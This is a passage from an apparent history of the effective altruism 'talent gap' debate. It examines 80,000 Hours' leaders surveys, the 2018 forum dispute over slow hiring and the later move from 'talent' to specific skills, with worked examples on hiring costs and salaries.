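The wording had changed too. In 2017 leaders had to imagine that the hire had not been available to anyone for another three years. In 2018 they had to imagine the person stopping work now, which meant losing someone the organisation had already trained. That might explain part of the rise in the medians, although 80,000 Hours also suspected that respondents had the previous year's published results in mind.

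The 2016 figures are harder still to compare. Twelve organisations had given a mean of $505,000 and a median of $307,000 for their last hire, but the question did not specify whether the donation was a single payment or an annual one. In March 2017, 80,000 Hours corrected its report to allow for both readings, putting the mean between $126,000 and $505,000 and the median between $77,000 and $307,000. It got the lower figures by dividing by four, the number of years someone in their late twenties typically stays in a job.

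In 2018, 80,000 Hours also approached people at animal and global poverty organisations, most of which were not in the main sample. Six of them answered the question about losing a hire, with medians of $275,000 for senior staff and $37,500 for junior staff, about an eleventh and a twelfth of the main sample's medians. Nine people from this group rated how short their organisations were of talent and funding, with averages of 3.6 for talent and 2.6 for funding on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to 2.6 and 1.6 on the main survey's scale. The two groups therefore felt about equally short of people but put very different dollar values on losing a hire. Six answers are very few, but a gap this large is a good reason not to treat the dollar figures as a measure of how hard it was to find staff. A dispute followed in October 2018 over what else the figures could mean.

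Another new question in 2018 was about urgency. Leaders compared their last good hire with two equally able people arriving X years later instead, and chose the X that made the two options equally good. If two people in X years are worth one today, the implied yearly discount rate is 2^(1/X) − 1. The median answer was two years, which gives 41%. Three people answered six months, which gives 300%. The median discount rate for donations was only 16%.

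80,000 Hours pointed out that a rate of 41% would make sense if early hires later trained and managed others. But a few respondents placed little value on a second hire because they had no use for another person with the same abilities as the first, which raises the implied rate for a reason unrelated to urgency. 80,000 Hours advised readers not to put much weight on the result.

### The skills leaders wanted

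In 2016, 10 of the 16 organisations were looking for generalist researchers, seven for managers, seven for web developers and six for operations staff to handle things like finance, offices and hiring systems. One respondent asked for experienced generalists, "as opposed to competent, young up-and-comers".

Later surveys asked leaders separately about the needs of their own organisation and those of effective altruism as a whole. In 2018, respondents could choose up to six kinds of people for each, looking five years ahead. The table gives the votes for some of the options.

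| Skill or trait | Own organisation, 2017 | Whole movement, 2017 | Own organisation, 2018 | Whole movement, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist research | 20 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| Management | 15 | 18 | 20 | 17 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 | 20 | 21 |
| Government and policy | 6 | 23 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning and AI | 9 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Web development | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Extreme enthusiasm for effective altruism | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
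| Philosophy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Government and policy experts got the most votes for the movement as a whole in both years, but few leaders wanted them for their own organisations. 80,000 Hours could not tell whether respondents wanted these experts to join governments, work on policy elsewhere or found new organisations. In any of those cases, applying to the surveyed organisations would not have met the need.

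Demand could also change faster than people could retrain. Web developers were near the top of the list in 2016 and near the bottom a year later. Operations rose from the middle in 2017 to first place in 2018, then fell to sixth in 2019. Management, research and policy stayed high throughout.

In 2018, leaders said that general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement usually decided whom they hired. Specific skills mattered less, which surprised 80,000 Hours. This is in some tension with its conclusion from the same survey that the movement lacked specific skills. Perhaps organisations created jobs according to the skills they needed, then chose among applicants by their other qualities. That would be discouraging for applicants, because judgement is harder to teach than a skill such as accounting.

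### Turning interested people into dedicated ones

At the 2017 forum, 22 guests also answered a separate survey about what most limited the community. 80,000 Hours had divided a person's involvement into five steps: hearing about effective altruism, becoming interested, taking moderate action (such as giving away part of one's income), doing dedicated work (such as working at an effective altruist organisation or researching AI safety), and achieving more once dedicated.

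Respondents thought the main bottleneck was moving people from moderate involvement to dedicated work, followed by helping dedicated people achieve more. They did not think it was reaching new people. The 2018 results were almost identical. Nine people from animal and poverty organisations put more weight on the earlier steps. 80,000 Hours agreed with the majority and had already shifted its material towards the last two steps.

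The question did not distinguish between two reasons why a moderately involved person might not yet have become dedicated. One person may not want to change career, while another may have applied for five jobs and got none of them. Better articles and conversations can help only the first. By 2019 the answer option was worded to attribute becoming dedicated to "better advanced engagement", such as deeper discussions, so a leader who thought the real obstacle was a lack of jobs had no obvious option to choose.

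The second kind of person may have been common. In the 2019 survey of the wider community, 607 people (30%) had applied to work at an effective altruist organisation, or planned to work at one, but had never done so, according to the EA Forum. That was about twice as many as the 296 (15%) who had worked at one. The larger group includes people who had not yet applied, so it is not a count of rejections.

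### Trust and training in the written answers

Some leaders had described the problem differently from the start. In the 2017 survey, 80,000 Hours asked leaders what they would do if they spent more money on attracting people. One answered that the bottleneck was more about "coming to trust and train people" than about a shortage of people who could eventually do the work. Another would spend the money on institutions to identify, sort and train such people. A third would move senior staff from fundraising to hiring, in effect using the money to buy management capacity.

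Others gave the more familiar account, and one thought that there were no additional qualified people. The organisations were asked what help they wanted with recruitment. One replied that it wasn't hiring much. Another suggested that the Centre for Effective Altruism run trial projects and send it the best people, so that it wouldn't have to do the first round of vetting itself.

Several answers are relevant to Naik's earlier question of why these employers did not just pay more. One respondent estimated that raising salaries by 50% might bring in 10% more hires and make existing staff 5 to 10% more productive. Total costs would rise by about 30%, since everyone would need the raise. Even this seemingly poor return may have been no worse than the alternatives, because the median answer on doubling funding implied that 30% more money would do only about 10% more good. Other leaders worried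 about fairness to existing staff, how high salaries would look to donors, and limits set by their host institutions.

80,000 Hours printed all of this in an appendix, below the headline that leaders reported "significant talent gaps". Such comments were more prominent by 2019, when the survey let respondents list constraints other than talent and funding. They listed management and onboarding capacity by far the most often. One organisation could have hired more researchers if it had been able to supervise them better. Another found it much harder to train people for new kinds of work than to find good candidates.

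### Who answered, and how carefully

Within days of the 2017 results, Jacy Reese made the first serious criticism of the sample in a comment on 80,000 Hours's EA Forum announcement. Reese, who worked at the Sentience Institute, a think tank, and had taken the survey, counted 14 respondents from organisations that build the movement or compare causes, 12.5 from those concerned with the far future, 3 from poverty organisations and 1.5 from animal organisations. (The halves come from an organisation that worked on two causes.) Reese argued that this group's preference for work on the movement and the far future was no surprise, and that 80,000 Hours should not have presented the survey as a general survey of leaders.

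Rob Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' director of research, replied that he had looked for organisations whose founders or leaders identified strongly with effective altruism. The Against Malaria Foundation did not qualify, though many members of the movement gave to it. He added that the report listed who had taken part, so readers could judge for themselves. Reese objected that most readers would not work out the caveats on their own. Reese seems right, particularly since people would use the report to choose careers.

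The mix of respondents was similar in 2018, when only six worked on animals or poverty. In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism's director accepted that its staff's networks had probably biased the guest list and that "Leaders Forum" was probably a misleading name.

Benjamin Todd later defended the sample in *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community* (2020). He compared the 2019 leaders with about 450 respondents to the wider community survey who had given themselves the highest rating for involvement. The leaders wanted 54% of resources to go to the long-term future, and 48% of the highly involved group named a cause focused on the long-term future as their top priority. Commenters objected that the core might agree with its leaders because people with other priorities had drifted away. Todd allowed that this could be a factor.

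Both sides were arguing about causes, and agreement about causes would not make leaders reliable sources on hiring. The main limitation of the hiring answers is that they came only from employers. Employers knew how hard it was to fill their jobs, but if they had wrongly turned down an applicant, their answers would reflect that only as part of the shortage. 80,000 Hours also had three of its own staff in each sample from 2017 to 2019.

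80,000 Hours expected that many of the answers were gut reactions, although some reflected years of thinking. In 2017 many people gave 1/x where they should have given x on one of the trickier questions. In 2018 some considered only the benefit to their own organisation when the question was about the whole world. Leaders ranked talent above funding across several differently worded questions, so the ranking probably reflects what they believed, but the dollar amounts deserve much less confidence.

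### First choice against second choice

None of the surveys up to 2019 asked about replaceability, which is what an applicant most needs to know about. The research organisation Rethink Priorities finally did so in 2024, when it surveyed 25 people at that year's forum for its *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*. It asked them to imagine a typical hiring round and put a price on getting their second-choice candidate instead of their first. It then asked about leaving the post empty, and about the value to the whole community of someone with the same lifetime potential joining it.

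| Mean value | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| First choice rather than second choice | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Filling the post rather than leaving it empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A similar person joining the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The figure in the first row is about a third of the figure in the second, so an organisation that loses its favourite candidate but hires the runner-up keeps, on average, roughly two-thirds of the value of filling the post.

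These figures are far below the means of over $7 million and $1 million from 2017 and 2018, but they don't show that leaders valued staff less than before. The old question was about losing an existing employee for three years, during which that person could not work anywhere else, and it did not allow for a replacement. Rethink Priorities preferred means to medians because means better capture the total value of many hires, but warned that they can greatly exceed the value of a typical hire.

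One commenter doubted that the leaders' answers were consistent with each other. Dividing the value they put on a senior person joining the community by the value they put on hiring their first choice over their second gives about 16 jobs, or a career of 160 years at ten years per job. David Moss, one of the survey's two authors, replied that it was better to compare the first choice with an empty post, which gives about five jobs. That is a more plausible career, but the calculation assumes that nobody else would have taken those jobs.

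Guests had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and two wrote afterwards that they had felt rushed. Moss suspected that if the values were too high, the cause was social desirability more than confusion. Few managers would want to value a colleague at only $20,000. The sample was also skewed, because the organisers had chosen guests with decisions about funding and the movement's public image in mind. Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism tried to reach a broader group by emailing about 100 organisations, but only seven people replied.

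By then, leaders at the forum also reported that their organisations could productively spend another $86.25 million in the following year, with a median of $5 million each. The median value they gave a second-choice junior candidate was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to the full cost of a hire, including taxes, administration and managers' time. For many junior jobs, then, an organisation that lost its first choice might do just as well to hire nobody.

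## The 2018 dispute over why organisations that prized their hires hired slowly

In the 2018 survey, the median leader would have wanted $450,000 to make up for losing a typical junior hire for three years, and $3 million for a senior one. When 80,000 Hours published the results in October, readers pointed out that these organisations hired only a few people a year and turned away candidates who looked qualified. An employer that valued recruits that highly should have been hiring every suitable person it could find.

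Peter Hurford's evidence was the hardest to reconcile with a talent shortage. He recruited for Rethink Priorities and its parent, Rethink Charity, and for a separate organisation, Charity Science. He reported no trouble finding junior staff, and had enough strong senior applicants that he was turning down people he would have loved to hire. Money, management capacity and a wish not to grow too quickly limited his hiring much more than a lack of applicants did. He later wrote that Rethink Priorities was overwhelmed with good candidates and was rejecting many of them even though it was growing as fast as it responsibly could. *An analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, by agent18, collected these comments and a similar one from Jon Behar of The Life You Can Save, which encourages people to donate to poverty charities. Behar was confident that he could find high-quality candidates if he had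 more money.

Hurford wondered whether he was less picky than other employers, better at attracting people (which he doubted), or wrong about how good his applicants were. One commenter replied that a talented applicant is partly someone who doesn't stretch an organisation's management or upset its culture. Many directors may have used the word this way, but on this definition any organisation with overworked managers will seem short of talent.

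A commenter called Alex, who had recruited for an employer outside the movement, suggested how both sides could be right. Suppose candidate A would do $500,000 of good a year in a job and candidate B would do $400,000. The employer should give up at most $100,000 to have A apply, since it could hire B instead. But if B, once turned down, would do nearly as much good elsewhere, the world gains almost $500,000 from A's application. Hurford could therefore be unwilling to pay much for more applicants while 80,000 Hours was right to look for them.

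But Alex no longer believed the assumption about B. He now thought B would more likely than not be out of work for a significant period, or would keep an existing job and donate much less than the sums leaders talked about. In that case, A's application would be worth much closer to $100,000.

### What a new hire costs

On 12 October, 80,000 Hours (2018) responded in *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire*. It allowed that the survey answers might be wrong, but its main explanation was that leaders had given an ex post value, meaning the value of someone they had already found, chosen and trained. An applicant needs to know the ex ante value, which is what an employer can expect from a hire it has not yet made.

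The two can be very far apart. Suppose an organisation hires four people (the numbers are invented). Two work out, and each does $600,000 of good over three years. The others leave within months, and each leaves the organisation $100,000 worse off. Finding and training each of the four takes senior staff time worth $150,000. When a survey asks about a typical recent hire, the director thinks of someone who is still there and answers $600,000. The expected value of the next hire is much lower:

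(2 × $600,000 − 2 × $100,000) / 4 − $150,000 = $100,000

The director might reasonably decide that senior staff have better things to do.

Much of this reasoning comes from GiveWell's *We can’t (simply) buy capacity*, an August 2013 essay by Holden Karnofsky that 80,000 Hours recommended twice in its answer. People often asked Karnofsky why GiveWell didn't research more charities. It had too few staff, though it had the money for more and was trying to hire them. Karnofsky argued that hiring often lowered capacity in the short term, because it used up senior staff's time in return for an uncertain gain later. Some hires had taken up more of that time than they ever saved, so he disagreed with people who thought that hiring would at worst leave GiveWell's output unchanged.

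He described what GiveWell had to do before a new researcher was useful. Senior staff first did the work themselves, often with several false starts, until they understood it well enough to teach and judge it. They then had to find tasks that were useful, possible for a beginner and easy to assess. Few tasks were all three, so a lack of suitable work sometimes stopped GiveWell from hiring. After that, they looked for candidates among people they knew, ran a trial period and, if it went well, made a full-time offer and provided more training. It could take 6 to 12 months or more from the start of the search to the new person's first day, and the job might have changed by then.

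Karnofsky thought that money could buy capacity much more easily when the work was well defined and similar to work done elsewhere. GiveWell had had far less trouble hiring contractors for bookkeeping and simple web development. A reader asked whether higher salaries would help with the harder jobs. Another guessed that beyond a certain point higher salaries would attract people who cared less about the work, which is close to one of the answers Naik received in 2014.

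80,000 Hours added that organisations have a limited number of hiring slots. It had received the standard advice to hire slowly when it went through Y Combinator, a training programme for start-ups. Nearly all the surveyed groups had under 30 staff, and fast growth makes a small team harder to coordinate and creates more possible conflicts between colleagues. 80,000 Hours called the increase in possible conflicts "factorial". That is an exaggeration if we count pairs of people, but a team that doubles from 10 to 20 still goes from 45 pairs to 190. An organisation that limits its yearly growth for this reason has a strong reason to fill each slot well. It will also reject reasonable applicants once the slots are full, however much it values its existing staff.

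A limit of this kind is partly a choice, and 80,000 Hours did not say how an organisation should set it. 80,000 Hours estimated that the roughly 20 organisations in its survey had hired 30 to 50 people in total over the previous year, or about two each. For an organisation of 15 people, two hires a year is cautious growth of about 13%.

The need to trust new staff also slowed hiring. Many projects wouldn't give newcomers important tasks without long training and mentoring, since even a capable newcomer can make a serious mistake through inexperience. Some organisations held unusual moral views or weighed evidence in unusual ways, so they couldn't rely on common sense to keep a new colleague's decisions consistent with the team's. For this reason, they sometimes turned away people who looked suitable on paper.

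Organisations also had reason to be cautious because a bad hire can do harm. One disgruntled employee can demoralise a team and temporarily undo the work of several good hires. 80,000 Hours wrote that even in well-run projects, a substantial fraction of hires don't stay long and are a net loss after counting the cost of finding and managing them. GiveWell had trouble predicting which hires would work out. Some of its outstanding staff had looked borderline on their CVs and in interviews, while some apparent stars proved a poor fit.

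These explanations are plausible, and the chief executive of another small research institution commented that Karnofsky's account rang true. But they are testimony from managers. Karnofsky acknowledged that he gave little empirical evidence, because he could not discuss individual staff, and 80,000 Hours did not estimate how much any of its mechanisms mattered. The explanations show that organisations can value their hires highly and still hire slowly, but not that the valuations were right or that organisations were hiring at the best speed.

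### Capacity to use talent

Hurford welcomed the explanation and agreed with most of it. He thought the real problem was the message, because large figures and talk of talent gaps could lead people to prepare for these jobs when doing so was less valuable than it seemed. He also hoped that organisations would put more effort into working out how to take on good applicants once they understood how many there were.

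The 80,000 Hours employee who had written the survey question said it was about past hires because leaders would struggle to predict the results of future searches. The employee also thought that leaders, if asked what they had expected of a recent hire before the person started, would probably answer from what they had learned since. In retrospect, the employee thought asking about past hires had probably been a mistake, because the value leaders expect from a hire beforehand and the value they see afterwards differ much more than most readers realised.

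A commenter named Joel was less worried about the dollar figures than about the phrase "talent constrained", especially next to "funding constrained". It would be odd to call an organisation funding-constrained if it couldn't use more money, yet people were calling organisations talent-constrained when they couldn't use the talent available. He wrote that they lacked "capacity to deploy additional talent", and suggested calling this a hiring bottleneck or an organisational capacity bottleneck. His description fits Hurford's organisations very well, and is the closest anyone in the thread came to what later writers called an absorption constraint.

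It fits less well where a job needs rare abilities. Greg, who wrote the most popular comment under 80,000 Hours' post, took up this difference by dividing jobs at organisations concerned with the long-term future into two rough classes. For the more senior jobs, an organisation would hire nearly everyone who was good enough, but few people were. These people might be ready to run a research group or manage an organisation's operations. They add little to existing managers' workload, because they manage others or need little supervision. Applicants a few years out of university find these abilities hard to acquire and even harder to demonstrate.

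Junior jobs have broader requirements and involve a lot of training. Greg argued that there would never be enough of them for all the talented candidates, because even a senior person who only managed and trained junior staff couldn't handle dozens at a time. But if an excellent researcher does three times as much good as a very good one, an organisation might still care a great deal about getting the best applicant. That could explain why organisations valued junior hires so highly even though many people were waiting for junior jobs.

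Greg called this a hunch, and he understood it might apply less to organisations like Hurford's, where good senior candidates were also applying. But it explains more of the evidence than a general shortage of either talent or capacity would.

Greg worried about people confusing the two classes. He imagined Alice, a 23-year-old management consultant, who reads that organisations want good people and decides she fits the description. She leaves a promising career, applies for many jobs, and ends up worse off. Greg wanted organisations to describe exactly whom they would always hire and to publish how many people competed for each junior post. He thought people should still apply, but not quit their jobs to do so.

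Todd still wanted more people to consider these roles, provided they had a good back-up plan. Denise, another commenter, asked him how much better the top hire would be if the number of applicants doubled. The gain would have to outweigh the time everyone else spent applying and the risk that frustrated people would drop out, leaving a smaller pool in later years.

Nobody in the thread estimated how much a larger applicant pool helps, but a simple model gives a rough figure. If ability follows a bell curve and the new applicants are as good as the old ones, going from 40 applicants to 80 improves the best applicant by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. That improvement matters a lot only if small differences in ability produce large differences in results and the employer can tell who is best.

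Todd accepted that there was a trade-off but was unsure how to balance it. 80,000 Hours had seen lots of people get such jobs after almost not applying, and he suspected it was still missing many others. A commenter called Khorton suggested that more people should consider each job but fewer should apply, which would require employers to state their criteria more clearly.

Other readers asked why the movement didn't create more places to work. If existing organisations couldn't grow fast enough, they suggested, donors could fund new ones or pay people as contractors. Todd replied that it wasn't that simple, because sometimes the problem was absorbing people and sometimes the best candidate was much better than the next. Another reader went further, arguing that if neither money nor applicants could make these organisations grow faster, it hardly mattered which of the two they would rather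 have, and people should put their effort elsewhere.

80,000 Hours partly agreed. It planned to direct more readers to larger employers that could hire many people at once, such as government agencies and existing foundations. One commenter feared that people who had heard for years that effective altruism needed talent would see a government job as a failure.

### Does costly hiring favour earning to give?

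80,000 Hours had written that its figures were most relevant to someone with a job offer who was choosing between that job, earning to give and direct work elsewhere. Alex thought this was wrong, because by the time an employer makes an offer, it has paid only to assess the candidate. The costs of training, building trust and risking a poor fit come later, and in his experience they are far larger. A person who donates instead imposes none of these costs, so any further evidence that hiring was expensive strengthened the case for earning to give.

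80,000 Hours added a line to its post saying that the numbers would be too high even for someone with an offer. Rob Wiblin, replying to Alex, estimated that about half the costs had already been incurred by then. He also thought the costs cancelled out, because a donor who pays for a new member of staff causes the same search and training. Alex answered that this assumes donations lead to hiring, when the post had argued that something other than money limited hiring. Extra money could instead raise salaries, pay for advertising or fund grants to other projects, which he thought was closer to what 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism had recently done with theirs. Given the post's premise, Alex's argument was stronger.

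Todd then offered a simple model of an organisation that spends $1 million a year and does $10 million of good. One more hire who adds $1 million of good raises its impact by only 10%, so senior staff may well have something more important to do than recruit. That would explain the slow hiring. But the hire still adds $1 million of good, which is more than most people could donate.

Alex objected that the $1 million leaves out what senior staff would otherwise have done with the time they spent hiring. If they would have improved the organisation by $950,000, the hire adds only $50,000, and a candidate who could have donated $100,000 should have done that instead. If they had something better to do, hiring does net harm. If organisations divide their time sensibly, they keep hiring until one more hire is worth about as much as the best alternative use of that time, so the last person they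 take on adds roughly nothing.

Todd agreed that the senior staff time spent on hiring was a reason against working at these organisations. But he pointed out that once you subtract every opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative you give up), all actions except the very best come out at zero or below, so a result near zero is quite good. Alex replied that he had subtracted only the opportunity cost of the senior staff's time. He had not yet counted what the applicant gives up by taking the job, so he considered a result near zero "awful".

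In his last substantive reply, Todd said he had been trying to explain slow hiring, not to value one more hire. He agreed that the survey figures left out the cost of finding someone, and that an applicant should use a lower number. He suggested subtracting one month of senior staff time. If that is worth five months of a junior's time, the value of a junior hire over 36 months falls by 5/36, or 14%. This would reduce the 2018 median of $450,000 to about $387,500.

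Todd did not think applicants should also subtract the time that managers would spend on them after they started, because leaders should already have subtracted it when valuing a hire. If a hire raises $1 million but costs $100,000 in salary and takes up management time that would otherwise have raised $800,000, a leader who loses that person should ask for $100,000 in compensation. Alex still disagreed but saw little value in repeating himself. Todd apologised for the misunderstanding, and they ended the discussion.

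Alex's reasoning is right for a candidate who only just gets an offer. It is weaker for someone far better than the next applicant, because that person is worth a lot even after accounting for the managers' time. Todd's reading of the survey question is the natural one, but nobody had checked whether the leaders read it that way. His 14% also covers only the search, leaving out training and the chance that the hire fails.

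### The four explanations in the 2019 recap

80,000 Hours returned to the figures in May 2019 with *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, which began by arguing that they were not absurd. GiveWell had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to its recommended charities, or $4 million per employee. An employee who improved the average impact of those donations by 3% would add $9 million in value over three years, which would still leave millions after a large deduction for management time.

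80,000 Hours gave four explanations for the high answers and said that it did not know how much each contributed:

- **Mistakes.** Most leaders had probably thought for only a couple of minutes. It is easy to picture losing a colleague and hard to picture how the team would adjust, or what it could do with the money. 80,000 Hours thought that leaders could easily have forgotten to count the management time they would get back, which was the very thing Todd had expected most of them to include. Some errors could go the other way, for instance if leaders overlooked that junior staff may grow into managers.
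- **Large differences between candidates.** A hire may be far more productive than the person who would otherwise have got the job.
- **Easy fundraising.** An organisation that can raise money whenever it wants will give up a large donation to keep almost anyone useful. A high answer then mostly reflects how little it needs the money.
- **Avoiding another search.** Someone who has already come through the hiring process saves the organisation from running it again.

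The survey has weak evidence against easy fundraising as the main explanation. The few animal and poverty organisations that answered felt about as short of money as the main group but placed far less value on keeping a hire. Ease of fundraising alone would not explain that difference.

80,000 Hours illustrated how candidates differ with three people, A, B and C, who would each take up 10% of a manager's time. It valued that time at $100,000 a year. The last two columns below repeat the calculation with other values for the manager's time.

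| Candidate | Yearly output | Left after $100,000 of management | After $50,000 | After $120,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| B | $110,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | −$10,000 |
| C | $100,000 | $0 | $50,000 | −$20,000 |

A produces only 36% more than B but is worth five times as much to the organisation. C produces $100,000 a year, which is good work by ordinary standards, but the organisation gains nothing from hiring C. This is because managing each person costs the same amount, and when that cost uses up most of what a person produces, a small difference in output becomes a large proportional difference in what is left. If managers' time costs less, the candidates are much closer in value, and if it costs more, the organisation should hire only A.

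This explains better than anything in the October post why an employer might prize its last hire and still reject capable people. It also shows why trust can matter more than ability. If B already knew the organisation well and needed only $20,000 of management, B would be worth $90,000 and would easily beat A. (The example leaves out salaries, so we have to assume that the outputs are what remains after pay.)

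Real candidates may differ even more than these three. 80,000 Hours cited productivity researchers who argue that scientists' output varies a hundredfold. It also noted that differences are larger among the very best. In a group of 100 people whose heights follow a bell curve, the tallest and second tallest differ by about as much as the 36th and the 50th.

The differences between applicants matter when hiring only if the employer can see them in advance, which GiveWell had found very hard. If an employer can't tell A, B and C apart, it can expect $20,000 from whichever of them it hires, and any one of them could drop out without changing that. If it hires A, and A turns out to be excellent, a year later it will truthfully say that losing A would cost it $50,000. So the harder it is to predict who will do well, the less a high value for past hires indicates about the value of the next applicant.

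Leaders' later answers also suggest that candidates differ less in value than in the example, where an employer who hires B instead of A keeps only a fifth of the value. In Rethink Priorities' 2024 survey, an organisation that hired its second choice kept about two-thirds of the value on average.

### A question with a genie

80,000 Hours also drafted a replacement for the survey question, which asks the leader of an organisation to compare two offers from a genie. In the first, the genie creates an applicant from nothing for the organisation's next junior or senior job. This person will be better than the next-best applicant by the same percentage as the organisation's last hire seemed to be when it was assessing them. They will then live a normal life and may do useful work elsewhere. In the second, the genie gives $X to whichever people or organisations the leader chooses, to improve the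 world as much as possible. The leader states the X that would make the two offers equally good.

Each odd detail fixes a fault in the old question. The person comes from nothing, so no other project loses them. The leader has to recall how the last hire looked at the time, which makes the answer closer to an ex ante value. The money can go anywhere, so an organisation with plenty of it no longer has a reason to treat it as nearly worthless. Both offers are gains, whereas the old question asked what leaders would accept for a loss, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

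80,000 Hours admitted that a more convoluted question is harder to answer by intuition, and that it had not tested this one. In a reply to the EA Forum copy of the recap, one reader advised against any question involving genies, because leaders never face such a choice and their answers would probably be as hard to interpret as before. Another reader pointed out that if a person can't work "for you or anyone" for three years, as in the original wording, the damage to their career might last much longer, and leaders may have included that damage in their answers.

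Behar wanted to drop the question. In a comment under the October 2018 post, he suggested asking organisations how hard they found it to fill jobs, how their pay compared with what staff could earn elsewhere, and whether higher salaries or more recruiting would help. These questions are less ambitious, but a leader could answer most of them from experience. The answers would also have shown whether an organisation that reported a shortage had tried paying more.

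### What the figures still support

80,000 Hours still believed that some of these jobs did an enormous amount of good, but mainly for reasons other than the survey. It took the survey as evidence that leaders thought very highly of their recent hires, perhaps valuing one above a six-figure yearly donation to the same organisation. This conclusion seems safe because it is only about what leaders believed.

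The figures are most useful to people who already have one of the jobs. If an organisation would give up a large donation to keep someone, that person probably shouldn't leave to earn money and donate it to the same organisation. This doesn't show that they should stay, though, since they could leave and donate to a project that needs the money more.

The figures are nearly useless to applicants because they do not show what the next hire would add, how much better the best candidate is than the second, or how many jobs there are. 80,000 Hours estimated that only 20 to 40 positions opened each year across about 20 organisations, and that under 10% of applications succeeded. It compared planning a career around these jobs to planning one around a single consulting firm.

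The original reading persisted. A later forum post, *Is earning to give more advantagious*, uses the 2018 survey to value a new hire at $1 million a year, then assumes that the best applicant is 5% more skilled than the next. The $1 million matches a third of the $3 million median, but that median was for senior staff whom organisations had already hired and trained. As A, B and C show, a 5% difference in skill need not mean a 5% difference in value.

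## The November 2018 revision from talent to specific skills

Benjamin Todd made much of the same correction in a forum comment six months before 80,000 Hours published it in November 2018. He was replying to Kat Woods's *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps*, which argued in May that people disagreed about talent and money because they had different causes in mind. Todd agreed that each cause has its own needs, but added that it was often clearer to name a particular type of talent. For example, he said that AI safety, unlike global poverty, badly needed people with deep expertise in machine learning. He stood by the general preference for direct work over earning to give.

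Even a single cause could be too broad a category. Woods had described AI as well funded, but one commenter pointed out that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which worked partly on AI, was short of money.

Estimates for the same cause could also conflict. A year later a user called ishaan, reading the post for Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme, noticed that Todd's 2015 essay had treated factory farming as the main cause short of money, while Woods estimated that animal charities had the largest talent gap of any cause. Open Philanthropy's arrival in the field explains much of this difference. On global poverty, ishaan suspected that Woods and Todd had measured different things. Woods had started from the money that GiveWell's charities could still use, whereas Todd expected effective altruists to bring in outside money for any good new project.

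### Which people, where and when

On 12 November, 80,000 Hours published its correction, *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, which addressed nine misconceptions. The organisation wrote that it had pushed the idea of talent gaps in 2015, had since noticed increasing confusion about the term, and was partly at fault.

In November 2018, 80,000 Hours argued that problem areas are rarely short of talent in general, but are short of people with particular skills. It wanted writers to describe those people as exactly as they could, and for AI it gave four profiles, from machine learning researchers to people who can run a small nonprofit. An employer often struggles to fill a post because it wants an unusual combination of abilities, so a talent gap may be evidence that most people can't easily help, which is the opposite of what many readers had inferred. The word "talent" was also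 unfair to people who failed to get these jobs, since it implied that they had none, when they might be extremely good at something else.

80,000 Hours proposed replacing the contrast between talent and money with eight kinds of bottleneck: funding, insights, awareness and support, political capital, coordination, community building, logistics and operations, and leadership and management. Most fields could use more of several of these.

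The shortages differed by problem. Work on global health was much shorter of money than work on global catastrophic risks was, so earning to give was a relatively better choice for someone who cared most about health. 80,000 Hours also complained that people treated a job at an effective altruist nonprofit as the main alternative to earning to give. Universities, governments and companies also had important jobs, and could take far more people.

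Needs also change over time. Some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier had recently attracted so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the top ones apart. 80,000 Hours saw this as a sign of progress in finding the right people, but it also suggests that the main difficulty in filling those posts had become choosing among applicants. 80,000 Hours also noted that organisations working on movement-building and global catastrophic risks were becoming able to take on more staff as they worked out their plans and established management teams. On this view, an organisation's capacity to hire depends on its plans and managers as well as its applicants.

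The needs that employers report are therefore an unreliable guide to choosing long training. Organisations often describe what they need over the next year or so, but someone choosing what to study is planning for the next 5 to 20 years. Demand for web developers, for example, was high in 2016 and low in 2017, so it lasted less time than a degree takes.

### What a shortage does not promise

80,000 Hours also cautioned readers against inferring too much from a real shortage. A field that most needs a certain skill can usually still make good use of donations. An organisation that highly values its recent hires may have better things to do than run another hiring round, for the reasons 80,000 Hours had given in October. A post that employers struggle to fill can also be hard for applicants to get. For example, developing meat grown from cells seemed to need outstanding scientists most, but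 very few people could realistically become one.

The article makes a rough calculation. A typical application process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants. Suppose an organisation is three times as keen to hire as usual and accepts three times as many. With 200 applicants, the numbers are as follows.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Typical organisation | 2 to 20 | 180 to 198 |
| Three times as keen | 6 to 60 | 140 to 194 |

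Each applicant's chances have tripled, but at least 70% of them still get nothing.

80,000 Hours suggested that organisations publish their ratios of applicants to hires so that people could plan around them. Readers on the EA Forum, where 80,000 Hours posted a copy, disagreed about how much this would help. One thought it would, since they would know not to bet too much on getting a job if 1,000 people were applying for 50 positions a year. Another replied that Walmart in Washington, D.C. accepts about 2.6% of applicants, yet nobody concludes that its jobs require rare abilities. Figures for the typical applicant could also mislead, because if the top ten candidates all have more than 15 years of experience, it makes no difference that the median candidate has less than one.

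The second reader's doubts seem justified, because an acceptance rate is a poor measure of how short of people an employer is. Organisation A, from the example at the start of this history, searched for a year and accepted nobody, a rate of 0%. Organisation C took 3 of its 40 suitable applicants, or 7.5%, although A was the one that needed people. The first reader's other idea was more promising. It was for employers to describe in general terms what set their best applicants apart, since an employer that has read hundreds of applications knows things about the supply of skills that nobody else does.

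80,000 Hours was unsure whether to encourage more applications, since it often saw people rule themselves out of jobs that would have suited them. It recommended low-effort tests, such as talking to a few people or sending in one application, and advised against quitting a job to try.

### Why higher pay may not be enough

The article's answer on salaries uses the same mechanism that owencb explained in 2014. Suppose an organisation with ten equally paid staff offers a 10% higher salary to attract one more person, and gives everyone else the same raise to be fair. If the old salary was $60,000, total pay rises from $600,000 to $726,000 (11 × $66,000), so the eleventh person costs $126,000 a year, about twice the old salary.

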